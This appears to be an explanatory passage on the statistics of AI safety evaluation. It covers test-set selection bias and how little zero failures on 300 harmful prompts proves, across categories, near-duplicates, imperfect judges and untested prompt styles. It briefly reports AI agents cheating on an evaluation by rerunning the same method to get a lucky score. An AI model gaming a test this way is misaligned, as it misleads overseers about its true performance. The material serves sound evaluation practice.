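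The developer should choose the winning rule on one set of tests and report its result on another. If 150 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating consisted of agents rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

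### Zero failures in 300 prompts

Suppose the trained model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful test prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. A 1% rate still matters when users keep trying, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

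The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for any single kind of harm. A test of 300 prompts spread over 14 categories has about 21 in each, and zero failures in 21 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. Lowering the limit to 1% in every category would take about 4,200 prompts in total.

Near-duplicates weaken the result further. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model treats all ten wordings of a request alike, the developer has in effect tested only 30 prompts, and the limit is 9.5%. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers also raises the limit, from 1% to about 1.2% for 300 independent prompts.

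These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If 5% of real harmful requests come in a style the test leaves out, the model could answer all of them. Its overall failure rate could then be nearly 6%, and adding more prompts of the tested kinds would never bring the upper limit below 5%.
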